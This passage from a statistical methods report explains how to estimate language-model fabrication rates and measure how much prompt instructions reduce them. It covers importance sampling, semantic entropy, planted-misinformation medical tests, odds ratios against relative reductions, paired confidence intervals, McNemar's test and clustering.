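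An alternative is importance sampling, in which the tester samples from an altered distribution that makes the rare event common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each event by its original probability divided by its altered probability. Suppose a particular fabricated response has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the altered one. Among 1,000 samples from the altered model, about 500 are the fabrication, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of an event. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. A thousand samples from the original model would contain no fabrication about 90% of the time.

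Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate the tail. They tested both on small models with one, two and four layers, using output tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model, while each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

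Wu and Hilton ran the models at temperature 0, so only the choice of input was random. In this report's terms, they estimated a rate R over a huge set of inputs rather than p_i, the probability for one question. They also looked for a single output token, whereas a fabrication can take many forms.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero, while the best version of activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a probability of one in a million becomes, for example, six successive steps of one in ten. This method often had lower bias, but the best version of extrapolation scored better when they penalized underestimates heavily.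 They too worked with very small models and single tokens.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to estimating p_i, because it applies importance sampling to the responses to a single query. The researchers alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, then reweight its output. A tester could in principle do the same for fabrication with a version of the model that fabricates more readily, such as the one Ferrando and colleagues produced by strengthening the "known" pattern. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

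Jones and colleagues instead use the ten highest probabilities in one set of queries to predict the highest in a much larger set. The probability they measure for each query, its "elicitation probability", is the same as p_i but for an unwanted behavior other than fabrication. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query, the one with the highest probability, by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 3.07 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of about 0.05, and 2.05 for 100,000 queries, or about 0.13.

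When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as warnings about rare failures but far too coarse to compare two similar prompts. They depend heavily on the few worst queries in the sample and assume that later queries come from the same source. The researchers did not test the method on fabrication.

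### Confidence and fabrication probability

It is easy to confuse p_i with the model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues measured uncertainty in 2024 with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups. If P(c) is the probability of meaning c, the entropy is

−Σ P(c) ln P(c).

It is zero when all answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. Four invented questions show that it can differ completely from p_i.

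| Answers over many attempts | p_i | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true year | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same invented year | 1 | 0 |
| Ten invented years, equally often | 1 | 2.30 |
| The true year half the time, "I don't know" otherwise | 0 | 0.69 |

High entropy is a useful warning because models often give varying answers when they lack a fact. Low entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In an example from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, a model asked to divide a third by a half divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6 instead of two thirds. The samples repeated the mistake, so the semantic entropy was 0. This is an ordinary error, but an invention repeated as consistently would also score 0.

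Simhi and colleagues investigated how often models are confidently wrong about things they appear to know. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different prompts. The model got between 3.7% and 13.9% of them wrong, depending on the model, prompts and question set. They then measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models and measures, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

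Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its confidence less informative. In the base version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, about 20% of these wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

If a model abstains when its answers vary, an instruction such as "answer only if you are sure" will do little to prevent fabrications it produces with high confidence. Simhi and colleagues tested several ways of reducing these confident errors, including a prompt that asked the model to reflect on its answer. The prompting methods did worst, followed by methods that abstain when certainty is low. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better.

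### Hard questions and ordinary use

Testers often choose difficult questions because easy ones produce too few fabrications to study. The resulting rate applies to those questions and can differ greatly from the rate a user encounters. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of difficulty by asking three models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers. Their main measure is the share of all names on the model's list and the true list that appear on only one of the two. It counts missing authors as well as invented ones, but the researchers found the same trend for invented names alone.

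For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates may overstate what chatbot users would see, because the prompt required a list of names and did not allow the model to abstain, and the models could not search the web.

An overall average would depend on how many papers from each citation range were in the test. The researchers sampled roughly equal numbers from 13 ranges. Papers with at most two citations made up about 9% of their sample but 36.9% of the 1.92 million papers they drew it from. Papers with more than 4,096 citations made up about 2% of the sample and less than 0.01% of the full collection. The sample average therefore doesn't describe a randomly chosen paper or the papers users ask about, which are probably better known than most.

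The rate over a set of questions is the average of its groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the set. The table combines GPT-4o's rates for the least and most cited papers, rounded to 98% and 36%. The proportions are hypothetical, and so is the effect of an instruction that lowers the first rate to 78% and leaves the second unchanged.

| Share of little-cited papers | Rate without the instruction | Rate with it | Reduction in percentage points |
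|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 18 |
| 50% | 67.0% | 57.0% | 10 |
| 10% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 2 |

The same instruction looks nine times as effective on the hardest set as on the easiest. If a tester reports the rate for each group of questions separately, readers can weight the rates to match their own mix of questions.

Choosing questions by their earlier results can also make an ineffective instruction seem to work. Suppose a tester runs the steady model once and keeps only the 20 or so questions on which it fabricated. The rate on these questions was 100% in the first run, but it would be about 20% in a second run with the same prompt. If the tester added an instruction that had no effect before the second run, it would seem to have removed four fifths of the fabrications. The split model would stay at 100%. To measure how much of a drop comes from the selection, the tester can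 run the baseline prompt again on the selected questions.

Simhi and colleagues' selection has the opposite effect. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly six times, so a new prompt could add errors but not remove any. In one case, Gemma-2-9B had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but answered "pentagon" when the prompt asked for information that was "fully correct and factual". This doesn't show that such a request does more harm than good, since the selection left out every question on which it might have helped. The prompt also went from three worked examples to one, which may have contributed to the new errors.

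## How to express the size of a reduction

Suppose a tester has measured a fabrication rate of R0 at baseline and R1 on the same questions with an added instruction. Medical researchers compare death rates with and without a drug in the same way, and the four measures they use also work for prompts.

| Question | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| How many fewer fabrications are there per 100 responses? | Percentage-point reduction | R0 − R1 |
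| What share of the fabrications disappears? | Relative reduction | (R0 − R1)/R0 |
| By what factor do the odds of fabrication change? | Odds ratio | [R1/(1 − R1)] / [R0/(1 − R0)] |
| How many responses need the instruction to avoid one fabrication? | Responses per avoided fabrication | 1/(R0 − R1), with the rates as fractions |

The percentage-point reduction matters most to someone who runs a chatbot, because multiplying it by the number of responses gives the number of fabrications avoided. The relative reduction suits readers who want a rough forecast and whose baseline differs from the tester's. The odds ratio is mainly for analysts, since logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it. The number of responses needed to avoid one fabrication, which doctors call the "number needed to treat", helps when an instruction has a drawback, such as longer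 responses or lost answers. If that number is 50, the user accepts the drawback 50 times for each fabrication avoided.

### One invented detail in each of 300 medical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested whether models accept a false detail that the user supplies. They created 300 fictional patient cases, validated by physicians, and planted one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or medical condition in each. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* cites a test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content.

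Six models responded under default settings, default settings with a mitigation prompt, and temperature 0, producing 5,400 outputs, or 300 per model and condition. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the mitigation prompt was a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It counted as clean if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or left the detail out.

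The caution lowered the mean hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that default rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%, with Distilled-DeepSeek doing worst. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23% with the caution. If the overall mean gives each model equal weight, the other five averaged about 69% without the caution and about 48% with it, so the caution helped them considerably less than it helped GPT-4o.

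Temperature 0 brought no significant improvement, perhaps because the most probable response was often one that accepted the invented detail.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs without a mitigation prompt and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 therefore did worse than GPT-4o without such a prompt and much better with one. Both are now older models, so their rates may not apply to current ones.

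| | Mean of six models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 66% | 53% | 65% |
| Rate with the caution | 44% | 23% | 7.67% |
| Percentage-point reduction | 22 | 30 | 57 |
| Relative reduction | 33% | 57% | 88% |
| Odds ratio | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.045 |
| Responses per avoided fabrication | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

For the six-model mean, the odds of fabrication are 66/34 = 1.94 at baseline and 44/56 = 0.79 with the caution, so the odds ratio is 0.79/1.94, or about 0.40. The relative reduction in the rate is 33%, so reading the odds ratio as "60% fewer hallucinations" would be a mistake. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* explains that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates only when both rates are small, for example below 10%. When they are larger, the odds ratio is further from 1, and mistaking it for the ratio of the rates overstates the effect.

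Verbal summaries can be just as misleading. In the Mount Sinai press release, senior researcher Eyal Klang says the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the mean rate across the six models fell by a third, and GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half.

The test measures only one kind of fabrication, repeating a falsehood planted by the user. It doesn't measure falsehoods that a model generates by itself, such as the birthday DeepSeek made up for Kalai. A response that left out "serum neurostatin" but cited a nonexistent article would have counted as clean. The cautionary prompt also warns specifically about the input, so it might do little to reduce invented references.

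Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, examined both kinds by testing five models on orthodontics. Of their 100 questions, 45 named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported. They checked citations against the publication databases PubMed and CrossRef.

### The same odds ratio at different baselines

An odds ratio of about 0.495 describes both a fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 50% to 33%. In the first case, the odds go from 2/98 = 0.0204 to 1/99 = 0.0101. In the second, they go from 1 to about 0.495. The table applies this odds ratio to five baselines.

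| Baseline rate | New rate | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction | Responses per avoided fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 5.2% | 4.8 | 48% | 21 |
| 50% | 33.1% | 16.9 | 34% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 81.7% | 8.3 | 9% | 12 |
| 98% | 96.0% | 2.0 | 2% | 51 |

The softmax formula gives some reason to expect an instruction to behave like this, at least when a single token decides the response. At temperature 1, adding a fixed amount a to the score of "I don't know" multiplies the odds of that response by e^a, whatever they were before. In the novelist example, increasing the score by about 0.65 raises the probability of "I don't know" from 0.30 to 0.45. The same increase would lower a fabrication probability of 0.98 only to about 0.96.

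The first row of the table shows a floor effect. With a baseline of 2%, even a perfect instruction can remove only 2 percentage points. The last row shows a ceiling effect, in which the model fabricates so often that halving the odds barely changes the rate. Some real tests come close to the ceiling. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models fabricated on 94% of prompts about nonexistent packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript code. Halving the odds would lower that rate only to 89%. A harmful instruction would also be hard to detect there, because the rate could rise by no more than 6 points.

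The relative reduction also depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the last row, fabrications fall by 2%, but clean responses double from 2% to 4%. The odds ratio does not have this problem, because counting clean responses instead only inverts it, from 0.495 to 2.02.

Ratios of rates are also limited when an instruction increases the rate of wrong answers. The note that encouraged GPT-5-mini to guess multiplied its rate of wrong answers by about 3.7. That factor cannot apply to a question set with a baseline above 27%, because the new rate would exceed 100%. An odds ratio can apply to any baseline between 0 and 100%.

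Because the measures depend on the baseline in different ways, they can rank two models differently. Suppose an instruction lowers model A's fabrication rate from 60% to 40% and model B's from 10% to 4%. The drop in percentage points is larger for A (20 compared with 6), but the relative reduction is larger for B (60% compared with 33%). B's odds ratio of 0.375 also indicates a stronger effect than A's 0.44. Someone who wants to avoid as many fabrications as possible would give the instruction to A first.

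The relative reduction and the odds ratio can also rank two effects differently. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that brief reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1%. The experiment measured obedience to unsafe instructions, not fabrication, but the arithmetic is the same. The relative reduction of 39% is larger than the 33% in Omar and colleagues' six-model test, but the odds ratio of 0.56 indicates a weaker effect than their 0.40. The absolute reduction was also smaller, at 6.5 percentage points compared with 22.

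### When the analysis separates the questions

Analysts often use a logistic regression that allows for some questions being harder than others:

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = a_i + b·x.

Here p_i is the probability of fabrication on question i, and x is 0 at baseline and 1 with the instruction. The question effect a_i is higher for questions more likely to produce a fabrication. The instruction shifts the log odds of fabrication by the same amount, b, on every question, so the odds ratio for each question is e^b.

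Calculating the odds ratio from the two overall rates gives a different number, even with unlimited data. The following invented example has equal numbers of hard and easy questions.

| | Baseline | With the instruction | Percentage-point reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 90% | 69.2% | 20.8 | 0.25 |
| Easy questions | 10% | 2.7% | 7.3 | 0.25 |
| All questions | 50% | 36.0% | 14.0 | 0.56 |

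The overall percentage-point reduction is the average of the two groups' reductions. The overall relative reduction, 28%, is also an average of the groups' 23% and 73%, weighted by each group's number of baseline fabrications. But the odds ratio is 0.25 in both groups and 0.56 overall, because a change of a few percentage points alters the odds much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, where the overall rate lies.

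Statisticians call the odds ratio "noncollapsible" for this reason. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* lists the difference and the ratio of two rates as collapsible. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the discrepancy would appear even in an ideal randomized trial, so neither sampling error nor an unfair comparison explains it.

That paper describes a case in which the equivalent of a_i is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the treatment changes every individual's odds by a factor of ten. For prompts, this would be an instruction that cuts the odds of fabrication tenfold on every question. The overall rate would fall only from 50% to about 38%, and the odds ratio from those rates would be 0.63 instead of 0.1. About 70% of the questions would have baseline probabilities below 5% or above 95%, where even a tenfold change in odds often changes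 the probability very little.

Real tests may have a similar pattern. Simhi and colleagues found that models answered most questions correctly either every time or never. In the experiment with safety reminders, all ten repeated runs gave the same category of response in 80.4% of groups. In *Refusing the Impossible*, differences between prompts explained 34% of the variance in outcomes across 17 models. When questions differ this much, an odds ratio from a statistical model with question effects will usually be further from 1 than one calculated from the overall rates.

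Two measures of the same reduction can differ and both be correct. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which gives guidance for trials that randomize whole groups, distinguishes marginal measures, which combine everybody's outcomes before comparing the treatments, from cluster-specific measures, which compare the treatments within each group first. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery* makes the same distinction for patients treated at different hospitals. In a prompt test, each question is a group. A company deciding whether to add an instruction for all its users needs the marginal effect, while a researcher who wants to know how strongly the instruction affects an individual question needs the question-specific one.

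Converting an odds ratio back to a rate is error-prone. Applying the question-specific odds ratio of 0.25 to the overall baseline of 50% predicts a rate of 20%, but the actual rate in the example is 36%. A report that gives an odds ratio should therefore state whether the analysis included question effects.

### Relative reductions and raw rates

The relative reduction can be a good choice when a test contains a higher proportion of difficult questions than ordinary use does. Every case in Omar and colleagues' test included an invented detail. Suppose that only one real medical note in 100 does, and that GPT-4o never fabricates on the other 99. Its fabrication rate over all notes would then be 0.53% without the caution and 0.23% with it. The absolute reduction would shrink from 30 percentage points to 0.3, the number of responses needed to avoid one fabrication would rise from 3.3 to 333,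 and the odds ratio would change from 0.26 to 0.43. The relative reduction would still be 57%, because the additional notes lower both rates by the same factor.

Medical evidence gives some support to the idea that relative measures carry over better from one setting to another. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* examined 3,873 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes. On average, ratios of rates and odds ratios were about equally consistent across the studies in each meta-analysis, while differences between rates were less consistent. However, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, note that others have challenged the arguments for this view. One problem is that statistical tests for inconsistency can be expected to give a positive result more often for differences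 than for odds ratios.

None of these measures of a prompt's effect is sure to carry over from one model to another. For example, GPT-5's baseline rate was 65%. If a caution had produced the same percentage-point reduction as it did in GPT-4o, GPT-5's rate would have fallen to 35%. The same odds ratio would have given 33%, and the same relative reduction would have given 28%. The actual rate with the caution was 7.67%, well below even the closest prediction.

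The main objection to reporting only a relative reduction is that it hides how common fabrication was to begin with. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* gives the example of falls from 10% to 5% and from 2% to 1%, which are both relative reductions of 50%. The first prevents one event in every 20 cases, while the second prevents one in every 100. An instruction that makes responses less useful might be worth adding for the first reduction but not for the second.

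People also respond differently to the same result depending on the measure. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it "halves" the risk of death than when told that it lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, or that 100 patients must take it to prevent one death. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that patients often misunderstand this last measure, the number needed to treat, and that it may make a treatment seem more effective.

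Reporting guidelines for medical trials therefore recommend giving both relative and absolute measures. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the widely used CONSORT guidelines, states that relative measures are generally more stable across baselines but can exaggerate effects on rare outcomes. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of published trials gave both kinds of measure.

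The simplest solution for a prompt test is to report both raw rates, as Omar and colleagues did. A reader can calculate all four measures from "53% without the caution and 23% with it", but can't recover the two rates from a relative reduction or an odds ratio alone. Adding a confidence interval for the difference shows how precise the estimate is.

When fabrication is rare, a report should give the number of fabrications and the number of responses along with the percentages. A fall reported as "from 2% to 1%" could be from 2.4% to 0.6%, a relative reduction of 75%, or from 1.6% to 1.4%, a relative reduction of about 13%.

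## Telling a small reduction from chance

A second test would produce different raw counts, because the model's responses are partly random and another set of questions would be a little easier or harder. A large reduction stands out from this noise, but a small one may be indistinguishable from it.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 400 questions, once at baseline and once with an added instruction. It fabricates on 48 questions at baseline and on 36 with the instruction, so the rate falls from 12% to 9%.

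| | Fabricated with the instruction | Clean with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated at baseline | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Clean at baseline | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The instruction seems to have removed 20 fabrications and introduced 8, a net fall of 12. But some answers would also have switched between fabricated and clean if the tester had run the baseline prompt twice, so the fall could be due to chance.

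### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, applies to a rate as well as to a single question. For N independent questions with one response each, it is

√(R(1 − R)/N).

The baseline rate of 12% has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/400), or 1.62 percentage points. The rate of 9% has a standard error of 1.43 points.

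A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its center. The baseline interval runs from 8.8% to 15.2%. If many testers repeated the experiment with new questions from the same source, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, which is the rate over all the questions the source could supply. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

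If the two rates came from separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.62² + 1.43²), or about 2.2 points. The interval for the 3-point reduction would run from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the data would be compatible with a slight increase in fabrication, no change, or a fall of more than half.

The same calculation shows that large reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. In Omar and colleagues' medical test, the interval for GPT-4o's 30-point fall runs from about 23 to 37 points.

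### Comparing the same questions

The invented test used the same 400 questions twice, so the tester can compare the conditions question by question. Each question scores +1 if the model fabricated only at baseline, −1 if it fabricated only with the instruction, and 0 if the outcome was the same. The average score is (20 − 8)/400 = 0.03, which is the same 3-point reduction. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

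28/400 − 0.03² = 0.0691.

The standard error is √(0.0691/400), or 1.31 points, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. It no longer includes zero.

Pairing helps because some questions are hard under both conditions. If the tester happens to pick many hard questions, both rates go up, and most of that increase cancels out in the difference. In general,

Var(difference) = Var(baseline) + Var(instruction) − 2 × Cov(baseline, instruction),

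where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two outcomes rise and fall together. Here the figures are 0.1056 + 0.0819 − 2 × 0.0592 = 0.0691. If the outcomes were unrelated, the model would fabricate under both conditions on only about 4 of the 400 questions (0.12 × 0.09 × 400), but it did so on 28. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2.7 times as many questions for the same precision. Miller calls this a "free" gain, though it requires the tester to keep the result for each question and not only the totals.

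Checking whether the intervals for two rates overlap can mislead. Here the intervals, 8.8% to 15.2% and 6.2% to 11.8%, overlap considerably, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. It uses only the 28 questions on which the outcomes differed. If the instruction had no effect, each of these would be as likely to favor the baseline as the instruction, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 20 or more heads in 28 tosses is 0.018. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.036.

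The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the instruction does nothing. The probability that the instruction does nothing is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible an effect was before the test. Researchers conventionally call a result with a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant".

The 0.05 cutoff divides results sharply, although the strength of evidence changes gradually. If one of the 20 questions had gone the other way, the split would have been 19 to 9 and the p-value 0.087. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a real example from HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 in its approximate form and 0.054 in its exact form. The interval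 is more informative in such cases because it shows which effect sizes fit the data.

### The dispute over small samples

The intervals above depend on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values has an approximately normal distribution. Researchers disagree about how many questions are enough. Miller uses the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts it above about 100 questions.

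Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when a model never fabricates during the test, because the interval then has zero width. For a single rate, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. Both are easy to calculate with standard software.

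In a paired comparison, the number of questions with different outcomes matters more than the total number of questions. Suppose that in another invented test of 100 questions, the model fabricates on five questions at baseline but not with the instruction, and there are no questions where the reverse happens. The normal interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points, which suggests a real effect. But the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the probability that five fair coin tosses all land the same way, so this result would not be very unusual by chance.

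*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many methods in simulations of tests with fewer than 100 questions. It recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no outcomes. This interval adds one to each of the two counts of differing outcomes and two to the number of questions, then applies the usual formula. It produced fewer false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method and did better in the worst cases. For the five questions, the interval runs from −0.1 to 9.9 points.

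Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.031 for the same data, so even well-chosen methods can disagree about whether a result is significant when the evidence is weak. For the 400 questions, the Bonett–Price interval runs from 0.3 to 5.6 points, almost the same as the normal interval, so the choice between them hardly matters.

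### More questions or more samples

A tester with money for more responses can add questions or ask the existing ones again. The better choice depends on where the noise comes from. Let d_i be the true reduction on question i, meaning its fabrication probability at baseline minus its probability with the instruction. If the tester samples K responses to each of N questions under each condition, the variance of the measured reduction is

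(B + S/K)/N.

B is the variance of d_i between questions, which is large if the instruction helps a lot on some questions and has no effect or does harm on others. S is the sampling noise, which is p_i(1 − p_i) at baseline plus the same quantity with the instruction, averaged over questions. More samples per question reduce only the sampling noise, while more questions reduce both parts.

The 400-question test collected one response per condition, so it gives only the sum of B and S, which is 0.0691. The table shows the standard error for two hypothetical splits of that sum.

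| Questions × samples per condition | Mostly sampling noise (B = 0.010, S = 0.0591) | Mostly differences between questions (B = 0.050, S = 0.0191) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1.31 points | 1.31 points |
| 400 × 4 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| 1,600 × 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 400 × unlimited | 0.50 | 1.12 |

In both cases, asking 1,600 questions once is better than asking 400 questions four times, though the number of responses is the same. In the last column, most of the error would remain even with unlimited sampling of the same 400 questions.

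Extra samples per question make sense when good questions are scarce or expensive, for instance because an expert has to establish each true answer. If a new question costs c times as much as one more pair of responses, the most efficient number of samples per question is √(c × S/B). With c = 10, that is about eight in the first case and two in the second.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared such designs while testing two ways for a model to plan web searches before answering a question. One design used 446 questions with one answer per search run, and another used 174 questions with five answers per run. Both had two search runs per question and used about 34 million tokens, but the design with more questions had a standard error 33% lower. It also needed about two and a half times as many search requests, so the researchers could not tell which design was better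 value for money.

Wang's results show that repeated sampling can make smaller differences detectable when the questions are fixed. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many samples lower this to between 2 and 4 points. Across many tests, Wang found that sampling noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than the variation between questions. However, these were comparisons of correct answers from different models, and the balance between sampling noise and question variation could be very different for an instruction that affects only certain subjects.

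A tester who collects four responses to each of 400 questions and enters them into the formula as 1,600 independent results will usually get an interval that is too narrow, because responses to the same question are not independent. Miller's solution is to average the responses to each question first and calculate the standard error from the 400 averages.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably make a small reduction easier to detect. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each probability becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison stayed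 almost the same (2.36 points at 0.7 and 2.38 at 0).

Differences between questions matter only if the conclusion is meant to apply to questions outside the test. A company whose chatbot answers a fixed list of 400 questions can set B to zero, because no other questions will come up.

The wording of the prompt can also add variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls among questions, prompt wordings and repetitions. With one wording and three repetitions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest call budgets, because they left out the effect of wording. A tester who wants to make a claim about asking models to be careful in general, rather than about one particular sentence, should therefore try several phrasings.

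### Questions that belong together

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 400 questions cover only 80 novelists, with five about each. An instruction that makes the model answer "I don't know" about a novelist will probably prevent several fabrications at once, so five questions about one novelist provide less information than five questions about different novelists.

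Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of questions per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same cluster. In a paired comparison, the scores are the differences (+1, −1 or 0). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 1.31 to 1.95 points. The interval widens to between −0.8 and 6.8 points. In this data set, any ρ above about 0.09 brings zero back into the interval.

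Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error only 10% larger.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that creates variants of a problem by changing details such as the numbers. When each of 100 problems came from its own template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points from one selection to the next. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.24 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. These figures apply to a single model's score. A paired comparison of prompts should cancel out some of the variation between templates, but not the variation that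 arises when an instruction works better on some templates than on others.

### The bootstrap and mixed-effects regression

The bootstrap can also estimate the uncertainty, by resampling the data. A program draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each question's two outcomes together. It then calculates the reduction for this new set, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the invented data, the interval is about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

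Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula and for clustered questions, where the program resamples whole clusters instead of single questions. But it cannot make up for a small sample. In Arawjo's simulations, no type of bootstrap interval for paired yes-or-no outcomes reached its stated coverage, even with 100 questions.

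Resampling clusters is also unreliable when there are few of them. When Qiu resampled the ten mathematics templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. This fell to 53% for programming tasks from two software projects, and to zero for tasks from one project, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results on other sources and widening the ordinary interval accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated designs.

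Mixed-effects logistic regression extends the previous section's model, which has an effect a_i for each question and an effect b for the instruction. It assumes that the question effects come from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread, rather than 400 separate effects. An analyst can also add an effect shared by all questions about the same novelist, or let b vary from question to question. If b is the same for every question, the model omits differences in how well the instruction works, which can make the interval too narrow for new questions.

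With one response per question and condition, conditional logistic regression, a simpler relative of this model, uses only the 28 questions whose outcomes differ between conditions. Its odds ratio is 8/20, or 0.40, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.91. The odds ratio from the overall rates is 0.73, which is closer to 1 because odds ratios are noncollapsible.

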